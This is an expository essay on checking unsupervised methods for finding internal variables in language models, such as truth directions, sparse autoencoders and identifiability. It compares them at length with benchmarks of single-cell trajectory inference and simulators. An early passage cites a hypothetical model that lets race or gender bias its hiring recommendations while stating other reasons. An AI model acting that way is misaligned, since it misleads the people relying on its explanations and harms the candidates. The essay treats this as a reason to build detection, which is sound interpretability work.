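# Validating the unsupervised discovery of internal variables in language models

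## What it means to find a variable without labels

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks, and many look for internal variables, which are quantities or categories that a model represents while it processes a text and may use to produce its output. Examples could include whether a statement is true, the day of the week, or the length of the current line. If people can label a few thousand example texts with the variable's correct value, finding the variable is a fairly ordinary statistical exercise. Unsupervised, or label-free, methods instead find structure using only the network's internal numbers, and a researcher then names that structure. Validation means checking whether the name is accurate.

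Part of the interest comes from AI safety, because a model's stated reasons for a decision may not match the computation behind it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that interviews job candidates, lets race or gender influence its recommendation, and gives other reasons for it. Reliably measuring what a model represents as true would help detect this, and deception more generally.

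### Activations and directions

A model first splits a text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability after "New Orleans is in", and "aardvark" a low one. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Anyone who has the model's weights can read every activation exactly, or overwrite one and let the computation continue.

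An activation with *n* entries is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a common hypothesis holds that features of the text correspond to directions in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum of such directions:

*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

Here *W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, and *x*ᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current text. The directions need not line up with the individual entries of the vector. For example, one can multiply word vectors by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next set of weights without affecting the model's output. Reading such a vector entry by entry is therefore not very informative, and researchers have to find the directions first.

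When labels are available, researchers usually find a variable by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the variable from the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which is to run the model on many texts, save the activations, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. For example, a linear probe trained on activations from a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones would give a direction that separates the two groups.

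### Truth directions, dictionaries and manifolds

Label-free methods replace labels with an assumption about the variable's form. For truth, the assumption can be consistency, meaning that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, whichever is true. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a single truth-like direction along which activations meet this condition. A later theorem showed that features other than truth can also meet it.

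A sparse autoencoder has a broader target, a whole dictionary of features. It is a second network that rewrites each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it computes

*z* = σ(*Uh* + *b*), and then *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

The list *z* holds one strength for each dictionary entry, or latent, and almost all of them are zero for any given input. The columns of *D* are the latents' directions, and *U*, *b* and *c* are also learned. The function σ sets weak responses to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*, with a penalty or a cap that keeps *z* sparse. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance (one for GPT-4 had 16 million latents), and nobody knows how many features the model has. Researchers name the latents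 after training, by looking at the texts on which each one is active.

The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only *n* directions in *n*-dimensional space can all be perpendicular to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Their overlap causes little error when few features are present at once. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, in which two features share one number. Let each feature be 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and store *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* then means that the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means the second. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens once in 400 inputs when *p* is 5%. A linear readout of the same number does much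 worse, since it can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor score for a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent. Elhage and colleagues saw superposition appear in small trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

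Some variables do not suit a single direction. Days of the week form a cycle, but a straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. A manifold is a curve, circle or surface in activation space along which a variable changes continuously. A label-free method can fit a manifold to a set of activations and give each activation a position on it. Shi and colleagues review reports of circles for days, months and years. They also review a report of a curve for a counting task, and note that a sparse autoencoder splits this curve into separate latents. They add that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, so even a clean circle leaves some doubt about what the model represents.

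### Why checking is hard

Label-free methods are most attractive for questions where nobody has the labels. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a test set for truth can include settled facts about capital cities but not the claim that string theory is the right account of quantum gravity, though people would like to ask the second sort of question. Settled facts are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them, so a direction that tracks either of these properties instead of truth would score perfectly on the test set.

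This kind of confusion has occurred even in a probe trained with labels, and a method without labels has even fewer constraints tying it to the intended variable. Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements, none of which contained a negation. After they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing.

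A structure can also look meaningful when the network doesn't use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper ran 300 film-review sentences through BERT, an older language model, with all the weights set at random, so the network had learned nothing about sentiment. A probe still predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance. Presumably the random layers preserve enough information about which words a sentence contains for the probe to learn sentiment on its own.

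Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) faced a purer form of this difficulty in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, when they tried to add to a trained model an explicit variable for the strategy it follows in solving a problem. The standard training objective rewards the enlarged model only for reproducing the original's answers, which the original already does without the variable. The enlarged model could therefore reach a perfect score without using the variable, so a good score was not evidence that the model used it.

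### When the data allow more than one answer

Even with unlimited data and an honest wish to find the real variables, the data may not single them out. Suppose that texts differ in formality, *z*₁, and cheerfulness, *z*₂, and that the two vary independently, each on a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted on paper, the texts form a round cloud, dense in the middle and the same in every direction. Now turn the axes through any angle θ:

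*u*₁ = *z*₁ cos θ + *z*₂ sin θ

*u*₂ = −*z*₁ sin θ + *z*₂ cos θ

Each new variable has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, which makes them independent for bell curves of this kind. So *u*₁ and *u*₂ describe the cloud exactly as well as formality and cheerfulness do, even though at 45 degrees each mixes the two equally. Collecting more texts does not help, because the distribution itself is round. A method that must return a pair of axes will return one, but its random starting point or some quirk of the procedure will determine the angle.

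Statisticians call a problem identifiable when the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer, up to harmless relabelling such as swapping two variables or changing their scale. The round cloud fails this test. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors *z* whose joint density is the product of their separate densities. Infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* turn *z* into new factors *f*(*z*) with the same distribution, while every new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere. Each account of how the data arose therefore has an alternative, with thoroughly mixed factors, that produces the same observations. The paper calls a representation disentangled if a change in a single underlying factor changes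 a single coordinate. A representation that disentangles the factors of one account must mix those of the other, and the observations alone cannot show which account is right. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not change this.

The theorem rules out success for arbitrary data, but success is still possible with assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose the cloud of data points were square instead of round. If the observations are a linear mixture of the two variables, the edges of the square reveal the axes, and a classical result guarantees recovery for independent sources that do not follow bell curves. Without the assumption of linearity, this guarantee no longer holds, and the theorem applies to the square cloud too. Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity in a similar way. If features are rarely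 active together, activations cluster along lines that reveal the features' directions. It is not known how far this assumption holds in real models. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis in which ideal sparse autoencoders recover the true features only under stringent sparsity.

A lower training loss also doesn't always mean a closer match to the underlying factors. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) studies contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related examples near each other. The best solution recovers the hidden geometry, up to rotation or reflection, when related examples vary in every underlying factor. But if some factors stay fixed, a distorted solution can have a strictly lower loss than any faithful one.

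Locatello and colleagues also studied the problem empirically, training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. They used six methods, six settings for each method and 50 random starts for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores; method and setting together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. Some runs scored well, but reconstruction error and similar label-free scores were little help in identifying them. When settings that had done well on one dataset and score were applied to a randomly drawn dataset and score, they matched or beat a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

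### Four claims that need separate evidence

Suppose a method returns a direction in a model's activations, and its developers call that direction the model's truth variable. They could mean that the structure is in the data, that it matches the named variable, that the model uses it, or that the method would have found the variable if it had been somewhere else. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

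To show that the structure is in the data, researchers can check that it reappears in fresh activations and from different random starts. They can also check that the result differs clearly from a suitable null control, a run in which the method cannot have found the variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same architecture with random weights as a starting point. This evidence is limited because real structure can still have arbitrary axes, as the round cloud does.

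Showing that a discovered variable matches the named one requires values of the named variable from an independent source, on texts where it differs from rival variables. For truth, these texts are negations, and true statements that are widely disbelieved. A plausible description of a latent is a start, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes a description that predicts when a latent is active as evidence of association only.

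Showing that a model uses a proposed variable requires a causal test, in which researchers change an activation along the variable and check that the output changes as predicted. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink in stock at the printer's, but nobody uses that information to find their way. Joshi and colleagues apply the same distinction to a model's refusals of harmful requests. Refusal is decodable from a layer if the layer's activations predict it. If altering those activations also changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect under the conditions of the test, though they may not be the only mechanism and the effect may not hold for new kinds of request. Causal tests can also mislead. An edit can change the output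 by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use, and deleting a component that matters can change nothing because other components compensate.

The remaining claim, about the method, is that it would have returned a different direction if truth had lain along a different direction, and nothing convincing if truth had been absent. A single success cannot establish this, because a method that always picks the most prominent direction in the activations will also be right whenever that direction happens to be truth. Testing the claim requires cases in which researchers know where the variable is and can move, weaken or remove it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a similar standard for work on models' explanations of their own answers, in which each favourable statistic comes with a control that matches the test in other respects but carries no trace of the variable, and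 only the excess over the control counts. The claim about the method is arguably the one that matters most for label-free methods, because nobody can check the answer in their intended use, so confidence in it has to come from the method's record on other cases.

### A precedent in cell biology

Biologists have faced a similar problem with developing cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, but it normally breaks the cells open, so each cell is measured only once and nobody sees what it would have become. Researchers must therefore infer the paths of cells through time, as *Optimal transport analysis reveals trajectories in steady-state systems* points out. Trajectory inference does this by ordering the cells of a single snapshot along a presumed process and assigning each cell a position called pseudotime. One benchmark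 compared 45 such methods, and according to *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model*, hundreds now exist, with no agreed meaning for pseudotime. In this field too, finding an order does not show what drives it. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* warns that trajectories from snapshots neither establish which cells descend from which nor predict how cells respond to a perturbation. A cell can sometimes be measured more than once. *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells* describes a way to draw RNA from a living cell, which its developers used to profile the same immune cells before and after exposure to a bacterial molecule. Most datasets have no such record, so developers of ordering methods have had to score their results against something else.

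## The benchmark of 45 methods for ordering cells

A tissue sample usually contains cells at many stages of development, so one sample can be informative about a process that takes days or weeks. *DELVE*, a paper on choosing which genes to analyse, states the assumption behind trajectory inference, which is that cells change out of step with one another and one sample therefore covers a range of the process. Cells with similar gene activity are probably at similar stages, so a chain of similar cells can stand in for the history of one cell. *Sceptic*, a paper on time-series data, distinguishes pseudotime from time, meaning when a sample was collected. Two cells from one sample share a time but can have very different pseudotimes.

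### From gene counts to pseudotime

*scShaper* (Smolander, Junttila and colleagues, 2021) divides a typical analysis into three steps. In the first, researchers discard poor-quality cells and rarely active genes, correct for technical differences between cells, and compress thousands of gene counts per cell into perhaps 2 to 50 coordinates. A common tool for this compression is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the cells differ most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

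The second step finds the shape of the process. Many methods sort the cells into clusters and join the clusters with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects them all with the smallest total length. If the clusters lie roughly in a Y, the tree will have a stem and two branches. A tree cannot contain a loop, so a method that relies on such a tree cannot return a cycle.

The third step places each cell on the shape. Slingshot, a widely used method, smooths each path through the tree into a principal curve, which runs through the middle of the nearby cells. Each cell takes the position of the closest point on the curve, and its pseudotime is the distance along the curve from the start. Monocle, one of the first two tools in the field, computes a similar distance along a tree. The user picks a root, which gets pseudotime 0, and the method works outwards from each parent to the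 cells that follow it (*Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-seq Data Analysis*, 2025).

An error at one step carries over into the next. In tests by Smolander and colleagues, the standard principal curve algorithm could follow a sine wave but not a spiral, presumably because it starts from a straight line, which cuts across the spiral's arms. Smolander, Junttila and Elo (2023), in *Cell-connectivity-guided trajectory inference from single-cell data*, also note that the usual automatic criteria for setting the number of clusters tend to choose too few, so the resulting trajectory lacks the smaller intermediate stages.

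### One format for 45 outputs

By 2019 developers had published more than 70 trajectory tools, and biologists who ran several of them on the same data often got contradictory answers. In *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*, Saelens, Cannoodt and colleagues (2019) tested 45 methods on 110 real and 229 synthetic datasets. They excluded some tools, including those that were not freely available or that they could not get to run.

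Some methods returned one number per cell, others a network of clusters, and others a graph that linked individual cells, so the team converted every output into a network of milestones. Milestones are landmarks such as a stem cell, a fork and two mature cell types. Each cell's position is a set of percentages across the milestones that add up to 100. For example, a cell that has covered 70% of the path from milestone A to milestone B is 30% at A and 70% at B. A cell near a fork, which has not yet committed to a branch, can be divided among three or more milestones. If a method returned only an ordering, the team turned it into a line between two milestones. If a method returned only clusters, the team placed every cell exactly on a milestone, so the trajectory contained no order within a cluster.

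The team also sorted trajectories into seven types of topology, meaning the overall pattern of connections. The simplest were a line, a cycle and a single fork. The most complex were general networks, including some with several unconnected parts. Early methods typically fixed the topology in advance and only ordered the cells along it, while most of the later methods also inferred the topology.

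Some methods could not run without prior information, such as a start cell, the number of end states, or the group to which each cell belonged. The team supplied this information only when a method strictly required it, and took it from the reference trajectory, so a method that needed the grouping received part of the answer. The advantage may have been small. In an early version of the benchmark, methods with prior information ranked in the middle on average, and the team found no dataset on which they did significantly better than the others.

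### Gold, silver and simulated references

For the real datasets, the team took the reference trajectories from the studies that had produced the data. Each trajectory grouped the cells into stages and specified how the stages were connected. The team called it a gold standard if the original researchers had established the grouping independently of the gene activity data, for example by physically sorting the cells before sequencing or by recording when they took each sample. Otherwise, the team called it a silver standard.

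Silver standards are partly circular because the original researchers had usually grouped the cells by clustering the same gene activity that the trajectory methods later analysed. According to Smolander and colleagues, the silver references among the linear datasets also contained pseudotimes inferred by earlier trajectory methods. A high score on such a dataset means that a method agrees with an earlier analysis, which may have been wrong.

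A gold standard avoids this circularity, but it is coarse. It places every cell of a stage on the same milestone, so it does not show which of two cells in that stage is further along. Independent evidence for the stages also did not always extend to the connections between them, because the team used the network that the original researchers had validated "or otherwise found to be the most likely". Gold standards were also scarce. Of the 216 line- and tree-shaped datasets that Smolander, Junttila and Elo later reused, 26 had gold standards, 54 had silver standards and 136 were simulations.

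Simulated data provide an exact position for each cell and as many complicated topologies as the researchers want, which the real references lack. The team used four simulators. One modelled genes that switch each other on and off, with random noise, and the others generated gene activity along a path the researchers specified. To keep the simulated data realistic, the team took the number of cells, the number of genes that changed, the rate of missing measurements and other statistics from ten representative real datasets. A simulator can still favour methods that share its assumptions, so the comparison with real data was essential.

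### Four scores for one trajectory

A method can find the right fork but put the cells in the wrong order, or the reverse. The team therefore measured accuracy with four scores, each with a maximum of 1.

The topology score compares the two milestone networks, including the lengths of their connections and the number of connections at each milestone, but does not take the cells into account. Smolander, Junttila and Elo point out that any two straight lines therefore get a perfect score of 1, even if they order the cells in completely different ways.

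The branch score measures how well the predicted branches group the same cells together as the true branches. For each true branch, it finds the predicted branch with the greatest overlap, where overlap is the number of cells in both branches divided by the number in either. It averages these overlaps, repeats the calculation starting from the predicted branches, and combines the two averages. For example, if a method splits a single true branch of 100 cells into two halves, the best overlap is 50/100 in both directions, so the score is 0.5.

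The gene score evaluates the result biologists often want most, a list of genes whose activity changes along the path. A statistical model predicts each gene's activity from the cells' positions, once with the true trajectory and once with the inferred one. The score measures how well the two resulting lists of important genes agree.

The position score compares distances between cells along the trajectory. Suppose four cells, A, B, C and D, have true positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. One method swaps C and D, and another reverses the whole order.

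| Pair | True distance | C and D swapped | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A and D | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score is the rank correlation between the true and the inferred distances, which uses each distance's rank in place of its value. The three true distances of 1 share the average rank 2, the two distances of 2 share rank 4.5, and the distance of 3 has rank 6. The mean rank is 3.5. Each pair of cells has one deviation from this mean in the true order and another in the swapped order. The products of these two deviations sum to 6.5, and the squared deviations sum to 15 for each order. With only four cells, this one swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 6.5/15, or about 0.43.

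The exact reverse of the correct order, with mature cells first and stem cells last, also gets a perfect 1, because reversing a line changes none of the distances along it. Smolander and colleagues call the inability to find the direction a common limitation of trajectory methods. The user has to supply the starting point, for example from genes already known to be active in immature cells. Some methods instead try to infer the direction from a measure of entropy, which relies on a general assumption about development rather than knowledge of the tissue.

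To rank the methods, the team rescaled the scores within each dataset so that easy and hard datasets counted equally, then averaged over topologies so that the many linear datasets did not dominate. It gave simulated and silver results more weight the better they correlated with gold results. The overall score was the geometric mean of the four scores, which penalises a method for doing badly on any one of them. A run that crashed, took more than an hour or used more than 16 gigabytes of memory scored zero, so the accuracy ranking also partly reflected speed and reliability. Most methods that inferred trees or networks could not finish within an hour on 10,000 cells with 10,000 genes each.

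### No best method

Results varied greatly from dataset to dataset, and no method was best on all of them. Even the methods that could detect most topologies were not the best on every topology. Slingshot usually did better on simple topologies, while PAGA, which builds a network of clusters, scored higher on trees and more complex shapes.

The methods also ranked differently on the four scores. Monocle and a tree version of PAGA did better on topology, whereas Slingshot was better at ordering the cells and assigning them to branches. A biologist who wants to know how many cell types arise from a stem cell might choose a different method from one who wants to know the order in which genes switch on.

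Many methods returned a topology that was too simple or too complex for the process. Slingshot tended to return too few branches, while PAGA, Monocle and some others tended to return too many. Some methods missed the topology of simulated datasets even when a person could easily see it in a two-dimensional plot. In the benchmark's early version, Slingshot found the correct topology for half of the datasets with a single fork or a single merging point, and Monocle, by far the best at recovering trees, got them right in 12% of cases.

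One of the simplest entries was a baseline called Component 1, which uses the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, as pseudotime. Surprisingly, it ranked among the top three of the 12 linear methods, according to Smolander and colleagues. Development was evidently often the largest source of variation in these datasets. A good score on such data is weak evidence that a method is specific to development.

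The team also checked whether methods scored similarly across the kinds of reference. Scores on silver and simulated datasets had correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 with scores on gold-standard datasets, which the team took as support for both the gold standards and the simulations. This evidence is useful, but the lower end of the range is modest: at a correlation of 0.5, scores on one source account for only a quarter of the variance in scores on the other. Some of the agreement may also come from the zeros for failed runs, since a program that often crashes will do badly on any kind of data. The correlations support using simulations to compare methods in general, but they cannot show that a particular simulated dataset resembles a particular tissue.

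### Agreement between methods

The team advised users without a reference trajectory to try several methods. To support this, it calculated how often a set of methods included a near-best answer, one that scored at least 95% as well as the best method on that dataset. The best single method gave a near-best answer on about 27% of the datasets. With six more methods, at least one of the seven did so on up to 74%.

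A user still has to recognise the good answer among the seven to achieve the 74%. The figure is also relative to the best method in the benchmark, which could itself be poor on a hard dataset.

One way to choose among inferred trajectories is by how well they agree. Saelens and colleagues recommend confirming a trajectory, and any hypothesis that depends on it, with more than one method, to make sure it is not a product of one algorithm or parameter setting. They also illustrate a consensus procedure that computes the position score between every pair of trajectories and keeps the one that agrees best with the others on average. A related suggestion is to run a method that makes fewer assumptions about topology. If it returns the expected shape without being constrained to, that is additional evidence for the shape.

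Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are prone to different errors. Nearly half of the methods in the early version of the benchmark used a minimum spanning tree, and several of the leading ones used principal curves. Methods that start from the same compressed data and join clusters in the same way can make the same mistake. Agreement on a linear order would also be unsurprising if all the methods followed the first principal component. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because at least one of the conflicting answers must be wrong.

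Common practice may weaken this evidence further. Smolander, Junttila and Elo describe the standard approach as trying different methods and adjusting their settings until the trajectory makes biological sense. A researcher who stops at the first result that matches expectations cannot count the match as independent support for those expectations.

Similar comparisons exist for RNA velocity methods, which use the processing stages of RNA to estimate which way each cell is changing. RNA-velocity wiki's *RNA-velocity benchmark* summarises a 2026 study by Ancheta and colleagues, who ran five methods on three developmental datasets and measured how consistent each method was and how far the methods agreed with each other. No method was best throughout, and the summary recommends using the results to generate hypotheses.

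### Stability and fixed random seeds

A method should also give a similar answer on slightly different data. Saelens and colleagues took a selection of the datasets and drew ten random subsamples from each, keeping 95% of the cells and 95% of the genes each time. They ran every method on every subsample and compared the resulting trajectories using the same scores as for accuracy.

Methods with a fixed topology were mostly stable, as expected of programs that can only return a line. Stability varied more among the others. Slingshot gave more consistent results than PAGA, which was more consistent than Monocle. Slingshot tends to return simple trajectories, which may have helped because they can change in fewer ways.

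The team used subsamples because repeating a run on the same data would have been misleading. Many of these algorithms make random choices, for example when they pick initial cluster centres. These choices come from a random number generator, whose starting value, or seed, determines the whole sequence. In a blog post also titled *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*, the team reports that the code of "quite a few" methods reset the seed to the same value in every run. Such a program returns identical output for identical input, even if that output is arbitrary. The method may still be unstable, because removing a few cells could change the answer completely. A user who ran it twice as a check would see perfect agreement and might well conclude that the result was robust.

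Even real stability is weak evidence of accuracy. Component 1, for example, should change very little when 5% of the cells are missing, whether or not development is the largest source of variation.

### How far the ranking depended on the scoring

The team had posted a first version of the study, covering 29 methods, as a preprint in March 2018. Slingshot ranked first, followed by TSCAN and Monocle, and the preprint described these three as "towering above all other methods". The published version again singles out Slingshot, but with PAGA and SCORPIUS in place of the other two, as methods that did well on accuracy, speed, stability and ease of use together.

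Much of the scoring changed between the preprint and the final study. Of the final study's four accuracy scores, only the position score had been in the preprint, and according to the blog post, the team took "quite some time" to settle on the set. The preprint had measured topology by counting the connections that must be added or removed to turn one network into the other. To select the final scores, the team wrote down rules that a good score should obey, altered trajectories in known ways, and checked whether each candidate score responded as it should. The final study also combined the scores in a new way and cut the time limit from six hours to one.

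Comparing the two rankings does not isolate the effect of these choices, because the team also added datasets and methods, including PAGA, after the preprint, and the published version's leading group reflects more than accuracy. A result within the preprint gives clearer evidence, because the methods and data stayed the same and only the score differed. On datasets with complex topologies, methods that could only return lines or cycles had significantly better position scores than the more flexible methods, but significantly worse topology scores. The ranking of the two kinds of method therefore depends largely on how much weight each score is given.

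### Later benchmarks, up to 2026

The team released its datasets and scoring code, which later developers have used to test new methods. In 2021, Smolander and colleagues reran the benchmark on its 69 linear datasets. Their own method, scShaper, had the best overall score, and its clearest advantage was on the gene score. Its cell ordering was not significantly better than that of Slingshot or Embeddr, another method based on principal curves. The rerun confirmed the problem with topology, because the two methods that could return branches did so on many datasets that had none.

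Papers that reuse the benchmark do not follow a single standard of comparison. *One Cell At a Time (OCAT)* used 28 of the gold-standard datasets and combined 16 scores into five. *A robust and accurate single-cell data trajectory inference method using ensemble pseudotime* (Zhang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) evaluated its method on 41 real datasets. Rankings vary so much with the data and the score that results from such different selections are hard to compare.

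*Beyond Visual Inspection* (Inecik, Luecken and Theis, 2025) examines the first step of the analysis, before any method orders the cells. It measures how well a compressed representation of the cells preserves a known trajectory. Its scores separate local errors, such as scrambled neighbours, from global ones, such as branches in the wrong order. Different representations preserved different aspects of the trajectory, which may be one reason a method's results depend so much on how the data are prepared.

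The most recent comparison, *scTimeBench* (Osakwe, Huang and Li, 2026), tested ten methods on eight datasets. These methods receive the sampling time of each cell, so they have more information than most of the methods in the 2019 study. One test used three human datasets with well-established lineages to check whether the methods could recover which cell types develop into which. Most did no better than a baseline that linked cell types at successive time points by the similarity of their gene activity, although several were good at predicting the overall distribution of gene activity at a time point they had not seen. Scores conflicted here too. In an initial set of three datasets, Squidiff ranked first on one measure of prediction accuracy and last on the others.

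Osakwe and colleagues also found that replacing recorded sampling times with pseudotime can improve a model. In a dataset on the development of the ovaries and testes, the share of early germ cells fell sharply at one time point, rose again, and then dropped once more, probably because of uneven sampling. A model trained on the recorded times stalled before it reached mature egg cells, but one trained on pseudotime reached them. In a pancreas dataset whose recorded times already followed development closely, the replacement had mixed effects and sometimes made the results worse. The 2019 study used sampling time as one source for its gold standards, so this finding suggests that even an independent reference can be a noisy measure of developmental stage.

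A more basic gap is that the benchmark included no data without a trajectory. Saelens and colleagues used real datasets with cells from different stages of a dynamic process, and every simulation followed a specified path. The benchmark could therefore show how well a method recovers a trajectory that exists, but not how often it reports one that does not. The 2018 preprint had listed a test for such false positives among its plans. In 2022, *Statistical evidence for the presence of trajectory in single-cell data* stated that no method was known to check whether a trajectory was present before trying to infer it, and proposed a statistical test to do so. Lim and Qiu, in *Quantifying the clusterness and trajectoriness of single-cell RNA-seq data*, later developed scores for whether a dataset looks more like separate clusters or a continuous path, since clustering will return clusters and trajectory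 inference will return a path from the same cells.

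## What simulated cells could not show

About two thirds of the datasets in the 2019 benchmark were simulations, so its rankings depend on how well simulated cells represent real ones. Of its four simulators, Splatter imitates the statistics of a table of gene counts without modelling what happens inside a cell, while dyngen models the cell's chemistry and derives the statistics from that.

### Two ways to simulate a cell

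*Splatter* (Zappia, Phipson and Oshlack, 2017) presents a program with six simulation models, including its own, Splat. For each gene, Splat draws an average activity from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers. It scales these averages for each cell, since sequencing captures more RNA from some cells than others, and adds random variation that is relatively larger for weakly active genes. It then draws each count from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur at a given average rate. An optional last step sets some counts to zero to imitate molecules sequencing missed.

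To simulate development, Splat sets average gene activity for a start cell and an end cell, divides the path between them into steps, and places each simulated cell at a random step. Most genes change steadily along the path, though the user can let some rise and fall. Such a path is nearly straight in the space of gene activity, so the direction of greatest variation will tend to follow it, and Splat's data should suit even the Component 1 baseline. Zappia and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a simulation written to evaluate one method can share that method's assumptions.

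Cannoodt, Saelens and colleagues (2021), in *Spearheading future omics analyses using dyngen, a multi-modal simulator of single cells*, start from a network of genes that switch one another on and off. The shape of the network determines the shape of the process. A chain in which each group of genes activates the next gives a line, and if the last group also represses the first, the process becomes a cycle. Two groups that repress each other give a fork. dyngen turns the network into chemical reactions that make RNA, process it, translate it into protein and break these molecules down. It then runs the reactions one at a time. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the current rates of all possible reactions, the next reaction is number *i* with probability proportional to *a*ᵢ, and the clock advances by

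τ = ln(1/*r*) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …),

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. At the end, dyngen samples cells from the run and molecules from each cell, copying the number of molecules per cell from a real dataset.

Like the trajectory inference methods it tests, dyngen assumes that similar cells are at similar stages. To define the true trajectory, it runs the network with only the genes for one stage able to change at a time. It then gives each simulated cell the position on this reference run where gene activity is most similar. If a process passed through two stages with nearly the same gene activity, dyngen could also fail to distinguish them when assigning the "true" positions. Its simulated cells are also independent of one another, whereas cells in a tissue exchange signals.

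### How closely simulated cells match real ones

Many analysis packages come with their own simulators. *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* points out that the accuracy of these simulators can remain unclear because developers use them only within one project. In *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues (2023) checked 16 simulators that can estimate their settings from real data. They took reference samples from 12 published datasets, simulated a copy of each, and compared the copies with the originals on properties such as the variability of each gene and the correlation between cells. The simulators generally reproduced the properties of cells poorly, and did worst on the correlation between cells. This is a serious weakness for testing trajectory methods, which rely on similarities between cells. Splatter,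 which 13 of the benchmarks in their survey had used, ranked in the middle on most properties.

The team then tested whether a benchmark on simulated data would lead to the same conclusions as one on real data. They ran nine clustering methods on eight real samples and on simulated copies of them. The methods were consistently more accurate on the copies, and their ranking on simulated data had little correlation with their ranking on real data. Simulated and real results agreed better for six methods that remove technical differences between batches of cells. A more realistic simulator did not necessarily give a more reliable ranking. The simulator muscat was among the most realistic, but its rankings were rather inconsistent with those from real data. SPsimSeq was mediocre at imitating real data but gave the most faithful ranking of the batch methods. Nobody yet knows which properties of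 real data a simulator must reproduce for a given task.

*A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Cao, Yang and Yang, 2021) had earlier tested 12 simulators on 35 datasets. It fitted each simulator to half of a dataset and compared the output with the other half, so that a simulator could not score well by memorising its input. No simulator was best on every criterion. Four of the 12 produced almost no genes that differed between cell types, however many the real data contained. None preserved the differences between patients, so simulated cells of one type were more uniform than real ones.

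Both studies left out the simulators that matter most for trajectories. Cao and colleagues excluded dyngen because the user has to specify the process in advance. Crowell and colleagues excluded all simulators of continuous processes because some or all of their data is invented, so it is hard to say what real data it should resemble. Crowell and colleagues also describe a trade-off that a better simulator may not remove. A simulator can copy the differences between groups of cells from a real dataset, but then there is no exact answer to score against. Having the user specify the differences provides an exact answer but may make the data unrealistic. dyngen's developers compared its output with a real reference dataset and found similar characteristics, but this is weak evidence that the simulated process resembles development.

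Duo, Li and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison that included trajectories in *Systematic evaluation with practical guidelines for single-cell and spatially resolved transcriptomics data*. They tested 49 simulators against 152 real datasets and found that six could not generate realistic data, including dyntoy, another of the four simulators in the 2019 benchmark. They think that when simulated data match real data poorly at the level of cells, it is usually because developers have concentrated on modelling genes. In 2025, *Multi-task benchmarking of spatially resolved gene expression simulation models* did a similar check of 13 simulators, using ten datasets that record where in a tissue each measurement came from.

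### One snapshot and many possible histories

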